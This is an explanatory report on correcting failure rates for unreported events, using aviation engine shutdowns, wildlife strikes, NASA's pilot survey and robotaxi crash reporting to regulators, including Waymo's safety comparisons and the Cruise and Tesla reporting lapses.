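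Researchers can estimate the percentage of failures that a database contains by comparing it with a list kept for another purpose. If an airport logs 200 wildlife strikes for its own use and 94 of them are in the FAA's database, the database contains an estimated 47% of that airport's strikes. Airports that keep good logs may also be better at reporting to the FAA, in which case the true national figure would be lower.

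The 91% figure for commercial aircraft that Wei and Heim cite in their review of reporting systems looks inconsistent with Dolbeer's 47%. Both could be true of the same strikes only if at least 48% of them involved other aircraft, such as private planes, and people rarely reported those. For example, if other aircraft accounted for 60% of the strikes, people would have reported only about 18% of theirs. The studies more likely counted different kinds of strikes or different years. Anyone using either percentage needs to know which strikes it covers.

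### NASA's survey of pilots

To find out what the official records were missing, NASA surveyed pilots by telephone from April 2001 to December 2004. Interviewers for its National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service (NAOMS) asked pilots how often they had experienced certain events in the previous 60 days. *The National Aviation Operational Monitoring Service (NAOMS)* (Connors, Mauro and Statler, 2012) reports that the survey covered nearly 20,000 airline pilots. Because the interviewers chose whom to call, they could reach pilots who would never have filed a report.

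The survey indicated about four times as many engine failures as the FAA knew about. At a press conference on 31 December 2007, NASA's administrator, Michael Griffin, said this cast doubt on the survey because regulators understood the rate of engine failures well (extracts in Nolan Law Group, *Data Dump Released & Criticized*, 2020). Griffin also complained that nobody had properly reviewed the survey's method or validated its data.

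NASA had also called the survey's rate of diversions implausibly high. According to a reporter at the press conference, the survey consultant Jon Krosnick had replied that NASA had misread the question, which also covered expedited landings. Griffin said he didn't have the reply in front of him and couldn't comment.

A few pilots gave answers that are hard to believe. The National Academies' *An Assessment of the Utility of NAOMS Data* lists 132 total engine failures from 82 pilots. Four of those pilots account for 46 of the failures, or 35%, and one of the four claimed 30 in 60 days. The table gives 56% instead of 35% because it divides by the number of pilots. Six of 215 pilots accounted for 129 of the 365 precautionary shutdowns.

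These answers explain only part of the gap. Without the four pilots, the number of engine failures falls from 132 to 86, which would reduce a fourfold difference to a factor of about 2.6 if the NASA analysts used the same answers. Double counting may explain more of the gap, because two pilots in one cockpit can both report the same failure. If an analyst scaled up the answers to all pilots without allowing for this, the event would be counted twice. Correcting both problems would bring the ratio down to about 1.3. Pilots may also have included failures from more than 60 days earlier, but some claimed 300 or more flights in the 60 days, and overstating flights makes the failure rate too low.

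The National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) recommended against using the public data for rates or trends. Besides the implausible answers, it found too many pilots of wide-body aircraft in the sample and some questions that were vague or mixed airline flights with other flying. The committee approved of some parts of the design, including the use of trained interviewers, but saw only an edited version of the data. GAO reviewed the project the same year and thought the design was appropriate, though sampling problems and other issues complicated the analysis.

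Connors and colleagues defended the method as a sound way to measure trends. An error that stays the same from year to year does largely cancel out when analysts look only at changes. The council accepted this in principle but noted that some errors might have shifted during the survey, for example if the September 2001 attacks changed how pilots judged events. Even a reliable trend would not show how many engine failures the FAA was missing.

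To measure that, NASA would have had to match individual engine failures in the survey with those in the FAA's records. The interviews gave it totals for each pilot, so it knew how many failures each source contained but not how many appeared in both. Asking for the date, airline and aircraft of each engine failure would have made matching possible, but also made the pilots much easier to identify. NASA was worried enough about their anonymity to separate their flying hours from their answers before it released the data.

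## Correcting a failure rate for missing events

An analyst can correct a failure rate by dividing it by the record's completeness, c, which is the fraction of failures that were recorded. If a record contains four shutdowns and c is 0.8, there were probably about 4 / 0.8 = 5. But analysts rarely know c well, and a longer service record does not reduce the error in their estimate of c.

### The thinned Poisson model

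Suppose a fleet's engines stop at a constant average rate of λ per hour, independently of one another. The number of shutdowns in T engine-hours then varies by chance around λT and follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If each shutdown also has the same chance, c, of reaching the record, the recorded and missing shutdowns both follow Poisson distributions:

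recorded shutdowns ~ Poisson(c × λ × T)

missing shutdowns ~ Poisson((1 − c) × λ × T)

Statisticians call this a thinned Poisson model. Stoner, Economou and Drummond (2018) used it in *A Hierarchical Framework for Correcting Under-Reporting in Count Data* to estimate how many tuberculosis cases were missing from Brazil's records.

A twin-engine fleet that records four shutdowns in a year of 250,000 engine-hours has a recorded rate of 0.016 per 1,000 engine-hours, which is under the FAA's limit of 0.02 for 180-minute diversions. If c, the fraction of shutdowns that are recorded, is 0.7, the true rate is 0.016 / 0.7 = 0.023, which is over the limit. The fleet would then average 5.7 shutdowns a year, of which 1.7 would go unrecorded. There is about an even chance that two or more are missing, which would put the year's real total at six or more and the rate at 0.024 or higher.

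We can't tell from the count which of these rates is right, because the count depends only on the product of λ and c. A fleet with a true rate of 0.016 and complete records will average four recorded shutdowns, and so will a fleet with a true rate of 0.032 and half its shutdowns missing. Their yearly counts will also vary by the same amount, so no statistical test on the number of reports can tell the two fleets apart.

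Analysts can separate λ from c only by adding information or assumptions. According to *Analysis and Methods to Mitigate Effects of Under-reporting in Count Data* (2021), one option is to find something that affects reporting but not the failures themselves. An airline's switch to a simpler reporting form might qualify, since it shouldn't change how often engines stop. Other researchers have tried to infer the reporting probability from how reported counts change over time. According to *Comment on "Under-reported data analysis with INAR-hidden Markov chains"* (2018), this works only if the researchers correctly describe how the true counts, which they can't observe, depend on earlier ones.

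*Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing* (2022) uses duplicate reports to estimate how quickly people report incidents. The first report establishes that an incident exists, and later ones show the reporting rate. If a known software bug gets two reports a month on average, a similar bug has about a 14% chance of going a month without any. The method needs several people who can see the same failure, so it would not work for a wrong answer that a chatbot gave to only one customer.

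### Corrected limits

Chance can greatly affect a count as small as four shutdowns. A fleet that averages 9.15 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours would have four or fewer about 5% of the time. If the record is complete, the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore 9.15 / 250 = 0.037 per 1,000 engine-hours. Dividing by c corrects the limit as well as the rate, so at c = 0.7 the limit rises to 0.052.

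The table shows the fleet at different levels of completeness. The last column applies the risk formula in EASA's ETOPS guidance to a ten-hour flight with a three-hour diversion.

| Completeness (c) | Corrected rate per 1,000 engine-hours | 95% upper limit | Chance of losing both engines, per flight-hour |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0.016 | 0.037 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.041 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
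| 0.8 | 0.020 | 0.046 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.7 | 0.023 | 0.052 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 0.5 | 0.032 | 0.073 | 4.3 × 10⁻⁹ |

Even with complete records, four shutdowns don't show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.02. The FAA compares its limit with the observed rate rather than the upper confidence limit, so it already accepts a fair amount of chance error in a small fleet, and missing reports add to that error.

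The chance of losing both engines depends on the square of the failure rate, so the analyst has to divide the estimated chance by c². This doubles the estimate at c = 0.7 and quadruples it at c = 0.5, which puts it above the European limit of 3 × 10⁻⁹. Like the FAA's index, this correction applies only to independent failures.

When failures are missing from the record, a longer record narrows the uncertainty around the wrong rate. Suppose the fleet has 25 times the hours, 6.25 million, and 100 recorded shutdowns. The recorded rate is still 0.016, but its two-sided 95% interval is now about 0.013 to 0.0195. If c is 0.7, the true rate is 0.023, which is outside that interval. The small fleet's interval, 0.004 to 0.041, included it. An analyst who assumed complete records would be wrongly confident that the large fleet met the limit.

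An analyst who must also allow for false reports can apply Rogan and Gladen's correction to the upper limit. *Verifying Elimination Programs with a Special Emphasis on Cysticercosis Endpoints*, which deals with a parasitic disease, in effect does this with an upper limit on the number of positive tests. With no false positives, the correction is division by c. The paper approximates the upper limit by adding a multiple of the count's square root to the count. This works well for 100 reports, but for four it gives 7.3 instead of 9.15. For no reports it gives zero, which wrongly implies that a lack of reports proves there were no failures.

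### When the record contains no failures

If a record contains no failures, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the rate at 3 / T. *Missing data as data*, which credits the rule to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, compares a city where 99% of people say they had no burglary with one where only 10% have answered. Nobody has reported a burglary in either city, but the first result is much stronger evidence that burglaries are rare. The limit for an incomplete record is:

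upper limit = 3 / (c × T)

With no recorded shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours, the upper limit is 0.012 per 1,000 engine-hours if the record is complete and 0.017 if c is 0.7. Both are under 0.02, but the limit rises above 0.02 if c is less than 0.6. For diversions beyond 180 minutes, the maximum rate is 0.01, and 250,000 hours isn't long enough to show that the fleet meets it, even if the record is complete. The fleet would need about 300,000 hours without a recorded shutdown, or about 430,000 if c is 0.7.

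The FAA can also approve a twin-engine airplane with as few as 15,000 engine-hours if the manufacturer does most of the Early ETOPS testing. With no shutdowns in 15,000 hours, the upper limit on the shutdown rate is 0.2 per 1,000 engine-hours, ten times the 180-minute threshold, so the service record adds very little to the tests.

When a drug trial reports no side effects, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they followed for how long. The rule of three addresses only the second question. Researchers who try to show that a herd is free of disease address both. They assume that some animals are infected and calculate the chance that every test would still come back negative, as *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches for substantiating freedom from infection* explains. If a fleet's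 true rate were 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, the chance of no recorded shutdowns in 250,000 hours would be 0.7% with complete records, 3% if 70% of shutdowns were recorded (c = 0.7) and 37% if 20% were recorded (c = 0.2).

A count of zero sometimes reflects poor reporting more than a lack of failures. Bradshaw and Blei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses*, found that 42% of annual records from US colleges listed no assaults, including records from schools with as many as 36,000 students. Their model starts from an incidence of about 4 per 1,000 people, based on national crime surveys. At that incidence, a school with 36,000 students would have about 150 assaults a year, and a count of zero would imply that students reported fewer than 2% of them. At an incidence of only 2.3 per 1,000, it would imply that they reported fewer than 4%.

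Software developers often rely on long runs without failures as evidence of reliability. Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, showed that the usual analysis gives too much confidence if testers may miss failures. They found that testing can still support a very low limit on the failure rate, but not necessarily with as much confidence as testers want. More confidence requires very strong assumptions about how well testers detect failures, and Ammann and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to meet them.

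In an invented example, an assessor thinks a chatbot is equally likely to never recommend a dangerous drug dose or to do so once in 10,000 conversations. She also thinks there is a 5% chance that the monitor can't recognise such errors at all, and that otherwise it catches 90% of them. After 100,000 conversations without an alert, she can almost rule out a dangerous chatbot with a working monitor, because it would have triggered about nine alerts. She can't rule out a dangerous chatbot whose monitor can't recognise the errors, so there is still about a 5% chance that the chatbot is dangerous. The chance would still be about 5% after another million conversations without an alert.

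*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) lists other pessimistic explanations for a run without failures. The test cases may all have been easy, or the procedure that generates them may never produce the inputs that cause failures. The assessor needs separate evidence to rule these out, such as a test of the monitor on known errors. A few failures early in testing can help, because they show that the tests can reveal a failure. One genuine alert about a drug dose would show that the monitor can detect errors, but also that the chatbot is dangerous.

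### Better reporting that looks like worse safety

The recorded rate can rise because failures become more common or because people report more of them. Suppose that in one year a fleet's true shutdown rate falls from 0.025 to 0.022 while c, the fraction of shutdowns recorded, rises from 0.6 to 0.95. The recorded rate rises 39%, from 0.015 to 0.021, and crosses the 180-minute limit even though the engines became more reliable.

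Reported wildlife strikes at airports certificated for passenger service rose from 12.70 per 100,000 aircraft movements in 2000 to 41.29 in 2024, according to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025). The rate of strikes that damaged an aircraft barely changed, from 1.40 to 1.46. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell by 64%, which suggests that people had begun to report many more collisions with small birds. The FAA concluded that the industry was documenting strikes better.

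If the true strike rate grew only as much as the rate of damaging strikes, the database contained at most about 32% of strikes in 2000. That agrees reasonably well with Dolbeer's estimates of about 20% for the 1990s and 39% for 2004 to 2008. But airports have worked hardest to keep away the large birds that cause most damage, so collisions with small birds may have increased more than damaging strikes did.

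The same comparison can show that part of an increase is real. At general aviation airports, which mostly serve private and business aircraft, reported strikes per movement rose 3.8-fold and damaging strikes rose by 77%. Better reporting probably explains much of the rise in reported strikes, but it is less likely to explain the rise in damaging ones.

Bradshaw and Blei had no equally reliable subset of cases for comparison. Reports of campus assaults grew by nearly 50% from 2014 to 2018, while the number of students hardly changed. Their model suggests that reporting rates increased over the period, but it relies on assumptions drawn from national surveys. A chatbot company that added a button for reporting wrong answers would have the same problem telling a rise in errors from a rise in reporting.

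### What to do when nobody knows c

The easiest approach is to calculate how complete the record has to be for the decision to stand. The break-even completeness is the recorded rate divided by the limit:

break-even c = 0.016 / 0.020 = 0.8

The fleet qualifies for 180-minute diversions only if the record contains at least 80% of shutdowns. For 120-minute diversions, where the limit is 0.05, the record needs to contain only 32%, so the approval would hold even if two-thirds of the shutdowns were missing. This calculation doesn't require an estimate of c, the fraction of shutdowns recorded, and it shows how much an audit would matter.

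The 0.8 affects which corrective actions are required, as well as the route. The FAA requires a corrective action for the cause of each shutdown on the manufacturer's list, with a few exceptions, including one for fleets applying for up to 180 minutes whose rate is 0.02 or less. At c = 0.7, missing reports would let this fleet meet the limit, and the manufacturer would not have to fix the causes of the shutdowns it did report.

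An analyst can also give a range. If she thinks c is between 0.6 and 0.9, the true rate is between 0.018 and 0.027, before allowing for chance. The limit is inside this range, so the decision remains open. The result also depends heavily on the lowest value chosen for c, which is usually the hardest to defend.

A prior distribution also specifies how plausible each value of c is. Suppose the analyst's distribution has an average of 0.8 and puts 95% of its weight between 0.52 and 0.97. For the failure rate, she uses a standard prior that favors no particular scale. The table gives the probability that the fleet's true rate is within the 0.02 limit.

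| Record | If c is exactly 1 | With the prior for c |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 shutdowns in 250,000 engine-hours | 74% | 56% |
| 100 shutdowns in 6.25 million engine-hours | 99% | 54% |

When c is uncertain, having 25 times as much data makes no useful difference, because the extra shutdowns provide no information about c. That much data would almost settle the question if the records were complete.

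A vague prior for c can make the answer useless. Bradshaw and Blei cite a 1998 result by Moreno and Girón, who treated every value of c from 0 to 1 as equally likely and used a standard vague prior for the rate. This made the expected true number of events infinite, because values of c close to zero allow for an enormous number of missing events. Analysts therefore need outside information about c. Stoner and colleagues used World Health Organization estimates that Brazil had detected 91%, 84% and 87% of its tuberculosis cases in 2012, 2013 and 2014. These estimates implied that c was probably between about 77% and 94%. Stoner and colleagues widened that range to about 70% to 96% because, in their simulations, a narrow prior centered on the wrong value produced intervals that often excluded the true counts.

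In a more cautious method, the assessor states only the beliefs she can defend, then finds the least favorable conclusion that fits them. If she is 90% sure that c is at least 0.8 and has no view about the other 10%, the worst case puts that 10% close to c = 0, where the true rate could be extremely high. She then can't be more than about 90% confident in any upper limit on the rate. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) accepts that the results can seem too conservative, and can even be zero, but argues that they show how little the evidence rules out.

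Audit data are better than any of these when there are enough. In simulations by Stoner and colleagues, adding some counts known to be complete reduced the uncertainty more than narrowing the prior did. But there are few engine shutdowns to check. If an auditor learns of five shutdowns from repair records and finds all five in the fleet's reports, c could still be as low as 0.55. She would need to find 14 out of 14 to show with 95% confidence that c is at least 0.8. A fleet this size might take more than two years to have that many shutdowns, so she would have to combine several years or several fleets and assume that their reporting was equally good.

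### Objections to a single correction

The model assumes that every failure has the same chance of being recorded, which is usually false. Dolbeer compared the FAA's wildlife database with an engine maker's list of birds sucked into engines. The database contained 43% of the listed cases for 1990 to 1994 and 83% for 2004 to 2008, about twice the shares he estimated for all strikes. An analyst who used the engine figures to correct the total for all strikes would have missed about half of them.

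Suppose three of the fleet's four recorded shutdowns led to diversions, and shutdowns of that kind are recorded 95% of the time. The fourth was brief, and brief shutdowns are recorded 30% of the time. An auditor who measured c only on diversions would correct the rate to 0.017. If she corrected the two kinds separately, she would estimate 3 / 0.95 + 1 / 0.3 = 6.5 shutdowns and a rate of 0.026, which is over the limit. The second estimate is less biased, but about half of it comes from one brief shutdown. Correcting each level of severity separately therefore requires a larger fleet or several years of data.

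Completeness also varies between operators. Among the 13 largest US airlines, Dolbeer found that reported strikes from 2004 to 2008 ranged from 6.31 to 59.82 per 100,000 movements. Dividing both by his overall completeness estimate of 0.39 gives 16 and 153. The airline with the highest rate would still look more than nine times as dangerous as the one with the lowest, even if the real difference was that its staff reported nearly every strike. A single correction can give a reasonable national total but can't be used to compare airlines.

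Analysts can let c depend on something they can measure about each operator. Stoner and colleagues did this for Brazilian regions, using the share of patients who began treatment within a day as a sign of how well each region's surveillance worked. They estimated that the regions slowest to start treatment reported cases about two-thirds as often as the fastest. The analyst has to know beforehand that the measure affects reporting and not the disease, because the model alone can't separate the two effects.

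A guessed correction is also open to abuse. A manufacturer with a recorded rate of 0.016 could claim that c is 0.9, and a competitor could claim that it is 0.6. After a bad year, an airline could attribute its higher rate to mechanics reporting more. If a regulator divided every airline's rate by 0.7, airlines with complete records would look worse than they were, and an airline could still lower its corrected rate by hiding shutdowns.

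These are good reasons not to replace the recorded rate with a corrected one, but weaker reasons for leaving c out, since that assumes c is 1, the value most favorable to the manufacturer. A regulator can publish the raw count, the engine-hours and the break-even completeness, none of which depends on the choice of c. It can also settle on a method for estimating c before the year's count comes in, and apply a correction only when an audit supports it. To remove the reward for hiding shutdowns, the regulator could use each airline's own audited c and assume a low c for airlines that refuse an audit.

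Manufacturers may also want to drop a shutdown from the count after fixing its cause. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* cites a 1997 result by Littlewood and Wright on software that fails during a test. They found it more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the calculation, and assume the fix changed nothing, than to restart the test from zero after the fix.

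## Comparing automated and human drivers when each reports differently

Robotaxis are among the few AI systems whose operators must report failures by law, and the largest US operator also publishes how many miles its cars drive. An analyst can therefore calculate a crash rate for that operator, but needs a human rate for comparison. Most figures for human drivers come from police records, which leave out many minor collisions, while a robotaxi's sensors can record a bump that barely scratches the paint. Dividing each count by its miles makes robotaxis look worse relative to human drivers than they are, because their crash records are more complete.

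### Which crashes companies must report

In 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, ordered a list of companies to report certain crashes. The current version of the order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as a robotaxi's, does all the driving, at least in some places and conditions. A Level 2 system controls the car's steering and speed while a human driver watches the road.

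| Outcome of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist hit | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Report within 5 days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000 | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |
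| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash began, so a company can't leave one out because its software handed control back to the driver two seconds before impact. The company may also have to report a crash in which its car touched nothing, such as when the car brakes suddenly and two cars behind it collide.

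The deadlines start when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from the car's own data, a customer, a news story or a lawsuit. The company must report an alleged crash without waiting to verify it. This gives a more complete count than a rule that covers only confirmed crashes, though some reports will be wrong. A company that fails to report fully and on time can face penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day.

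### What changed in 2025

NHTSA eased the order from 16 June 2025, though some people had expected the new US administration to repeal it, according to Sidley's *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*. The agency dropped the one-day deadline for the worst crashes and added the $1,000 threshold for minor ones. Its chief counsel said the changes would let developers "spend less time on unnecessary process" (FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous vehicle regulations* (2025)).

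The threshold makes the counts before and after June 2025 hard to compare. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has 200 crashes a year, and in 60 of them another driver gently bumps a stationary robotaxi. Under the new rule the company reports 140, so the count falls by 30% even though the driving has not improved.

NHTSA also removed two requirements that helped show whether the reports were complete. Companies used to file a report every month, even if they had no crashes. Now a company that sends nothing may have had no crashes or may have forgotten to report them. Companies that shared responsibility for a vehicle also used to report the same crash separately. Now one report is generally enough, so there is often no second list to check the first against. The agency considered the extra reports an unnecessary burden, and two companies relying on the same car's data would not have been independent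 sources anyway.

In May 2026 NHTSA asked the White House budget office for three more years of permission to collect the reports. Its notice of the request, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), lists 106 companies under the order. NHTSA turned down proposals to collect mileage, include near misses and have reports independently verified, which it said would delay them. It does compare the reports with police records, news stories and consumer complaints to look for missing crashes. The order runs until April 2028, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

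NHTSA expects about 2,810 five-day reports a year on automated driving systems and 3,704 on Level 2 systems. These totals are surprisingly close, given that millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems and far fewer can drive themselves. Robotaxis drive all day among pedestrians and cyclists, and a tow-away by itself triggers a report only for automated driving systems, but missing Level 2 reports probably explain part of the closeness. The agency's web page on the data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that a carmaker may never learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. A carmaker whose vehicles send crash data automatically can therefore report more crashes than a competitor whose cars crash just as often.

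### Human crashes that never reach the police

Many drivers who scrape another car in a parking lot exchange phone numbers and leave without calling the police. In a 2023 report on the cost of US crashes, NHTSA estimated that police have no record of about 60% of crashes that damage only property and about 32% of crashes that injure someone. Police learn of nearly every fatal crash.

| Type of crash | Estimated share missing from police records | Real crashes for each recorded one |
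| --- | --- | --- |
| Property damage only | 60% | 2.5 |
| Injury | 32% | 1.5 |
| Fatal | Close to none | 1 |

Adjusting for underreporting matters most for minor crashes. Suppose a robotaxi fleet has six minor collisions per million miles and police records show three for human drivers. Unadjusted, the robotaxis' rate is twice as high. If police miss 60% of minor human crashes, the human rate is actually 7.5 and the robotaxis' rate is 20% lower. If police miss only 40%, the human rate is 5 and the robotaxis' rate is 20% higher. Estimates of how many crashes police miss can't settle a comparison this close, because they rest largely on a telephone survey of drivers and one national figure may not fit every city.

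Even an adjusted human rate leaves out the lightest contacts, which many drivers would not call crashes. In an older edition of its safety figures, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, estimated that 45% of the crashes it had reported under the order changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. The share ranged from 42% in Phoenix to 51% in Austin. Waymo said it could not yet confidently compare such crashes with human ones.

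*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) shows how easily an analyst can mix the two kinds of record. It divides incidents in the AI Incident Database by the miles that companies testing automated cars reported to California, and gets 1.67 per million miles. This rate is not directly comparable to the similar figure for human drivers nationally, roughly 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. The paper warns that the incidents include near misses and software faults that no human driver would report, and that some happened outside California, although all the miles were driven there.

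The two rates also count crashes differently. If two people each drive a million miles and then collide with each other, there is one crash in two million miles, but each driver has had one crash in a million. A company's rate is like the individual driver's. If the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles, a national rate of 2.1 crashes per million miles means drivers average about 3.8 per million miles. Careful studies therefore count crashed vehicles instead of crashes.

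### Waymo's comparisons

An analyst can raise the human count to allow for unreported crashes, or remove the robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. Waymo (2023) suggested the second approach after its first million miles without anyone in the driver's seat. Its cars had only two collisions that human drivers would typically report to the police, too few to conclude much from.

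In 2024 Kusano and colleagues at Waymo published a comparison covering 7.1 million miles. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that Waymo's rate of police-reported crashes was 55% below the human benchmark and its rate of injury crashes was 80% below. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) notes that the study corrected for vehicle type, road type and underreporting. If the injury benchmark was raised on the assumption that 32% of human crashes were missing from the records, the 80% reduction would have been about 71% without that correction.

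A second study by Kusano and colleagues, in 2025, covered 56.7 million miles and divided crashes into 11 types. Waymo's largest reduction was in collisions with other vehicles at intersections, which were 96% lower than the benchmark, according to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*.

Waymo's latest figures cover 270 million miles through June 2026 in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Waymo published the main results on 24 September 2026, and the rest are on its online safety hub. The last two columns are approximate because they were calculated from Waymo's rounded percentages.

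| Type of crash | Reduction compared with human drivers | Fewer crashes | Expected from human drivers over the same miles | Waymo crashes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Any injury | 82% | 841 | 1,026 | 185 |
| Airbag deployment | 82% | 357 | 435 | 78 |
| Serious injury or worse | 95% | 55 | 58 | 3 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% | 87 | 94 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% | 56 | 65 | 9 |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 82% | 36 | 44 | 8 |

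If the injury benchmark again allows for 32% of human crashes being unreported, removing that adjustment would lower the expected number of injury crashes from 1,026 to about 697. Waymo's reduction would fall from 82% to about 74%, which doesn't change the conclusion. Waymo would match the unadjusted benchmark only if its own record were missing nearly three-quarters of its injury crashes.

The crash record for an automated car probably isn't complete, even though the car is covered in cameras. A passenger who feels fine after a collision may wake up the next day with neck pain and never tell the company. NHTSA requires companies to update a report when they learn something new, but doesn't require them to look for new information.

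### Airbags and serious injuries

Comparisons based on airbag deployments or serious injuries depend less on who chose to report. It is clear whether an airbag inflated, and the car usually needs towing or repair afterward. A serious injury usually brings an ambulance and a police officer, whether a person or an automated system was driving. Police may still miss a few of these crashes, which would make the human rate slightly too low and tilt the comparison in favor of human drivers.

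These outcomes are still not perfectly comparable. Airbags inflate at different crash forces in different car models, and a police officer may not record whether they inflated. Airbag inflation is also a poor measure of danger to people outside the car, because hitting a pedestrian often doesn't trigger it.

Serious crashes are also rare, so the results are uncertain even after 270 million miles. With three serious-injury crashes, and allowing only for chance, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85% to 99%. Allowing for error in the human benchmark would widen that range. If the company had failed to learn of three more such crashes, the estimated reduction would fall from 95% to 90%.

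An analyst who looks only at serious crashes will also notice new problems later. If a software update makes the cars misjudge gaps when parking, the problem may show up in minor collisions within weeks but never affect the serious-injury rate. Minor crashes are therefore useful for comparing a fleet with its own earlier record, as long as the reporting rules stay the same.

### Crashes that companies left out or reported late

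On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise reported the crash to NHTSA, but its first written report left out the dragging.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had shown it only the part of the video before the car moved again, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash. Lawyers Cruise hired to investigate blamed poor leadership and judgement, and found that the evidence did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. In 2024, however, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accepted a $500,000 criminal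 fine after admitting that it had filed a false report to influence a federal investigation.

Cruise reported its crash but left out the most important fact, that the car had moved with a person trapped underneath. The omission would not have changed anyone's crash rate, because the crash itself was reported. Cruise later recalled all 950 of its cars to change how they behaved after a collision. An auditor who only checked that each crash was on the list would have missed the omission, and would have had to compare the written report with the video to find it.

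In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry because many of Tesla's reports described crashes that had happened several months earlier. NHTSA's reporting order had required Tesla to report most of them within one or five days of learning about them. Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed. NHTSA noticed the delays because each report gives the date of the crash. The dates can't reveal a crash that Tesla never reported, so the agency also set out to learn whether any reports were still missing.

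According to NHTSA, companies reporting under earlier versions of the order sometimes labeled a Level 2 system as an automated driving system, or the other way around. Each such error moves a crash from one group's count to the other's without changing the total. The agency is working with the companies to correct these reports.

The newest gap concerns failures that are not crashes. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA wrote to developers of driverless cars on 8 July 2026 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes and blocked ambulances. If a robotaxi delays an ambulance by two minutes, a patient may die without any vehicle touching another, and the crash reports would not show it.

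### Criticisms of the comparisons

Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. Comparing them with the average American driver would be misleading, because that driver also covers long distances on highways, where there are fewer crashes per mile. Waymo addresses this by using human crash rates for surface streets, but the match is still imperfect. Within one city, a robotaxi service can choose where to stop and pull its cars off the road in bad weather, and police data don't show exactly when and where human drivers covered their miles.

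Insurance claims help answer another objection, that Waymo's cars are newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims for Waymo than for human drivers overall. Compared with people driving the latest generation of cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%.

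Claims are also useful because they don't depend on a police report, and even someone with only a dented door has a financial reason to file a claim. But liability claims depend partly on who was at fault. If a human driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, the claim will normally go to that driver's insurer, so a low rate of liability claims doesn't mean that robotaxis were in few crashes.

Robotaxi companies employ people who can advise a car from a distance when it gets stuck, so critics say the crash rate doesn't measure the software alone. The combined rate for software and staff is the right one for a passenger deciding whether to get in. An engine shutdown rate likewise includes the effect of good mechanics. The combined rate would be weaker evidence about a future service with fewer remote staff per car.

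The most serious criticism is that Waymo analyses its own record. Outsiders can check much of the work, since the crash reports are public and the human benchmarks come from government data, and at least the 56.7 million mile study was peer reviewed. But they can't easily check how many miles Waymo's cars have driven, because NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, which it says is not meant for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* had to rely on totals that Waymo had published. An error in the mileage is unlikely to explain the result, however, because Waymo's injury rate would match the adjusted benchmark only if its cars had driven about 49 million miles instead of 270 million.

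*Where ADS Crashes Differ* avoids the problem by not using miles. It compares the mix of crash types in driverless cars from 2021 to 2024 with the mix in human crashes, and tests different assumptions about which crashes the police would have recorded. Suppose human drivers have 100 crashes, 30 of them at intersections. A fleet that cuts total crashes by 80% and intersection crashes by 96% would have 20 crashes, about one of them at an intersection, so the intersection share would fall from 30% to 6%. The paper's results agree in direction with Waymo's for intersection and single-vehicle crashes. The method covers every company that files reports, but it can't show whether a company's cars crash more or less often than human drivers do. A fleet with ten times as many crashes could have the same mix, so the crash rates of Waymo's competitors remain unknown unless they publish their miles.

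### What chatbots and software agents lack

A car crash leaves physical evidence that people outside the company can see. If a robotaxi dents a parked car, the owner will find the dent even if the robotaxi's sensors missed the contact. The police, a hospital or an insurer may also have a record. A chatbot's wrong answer usually leaves no such evidence.

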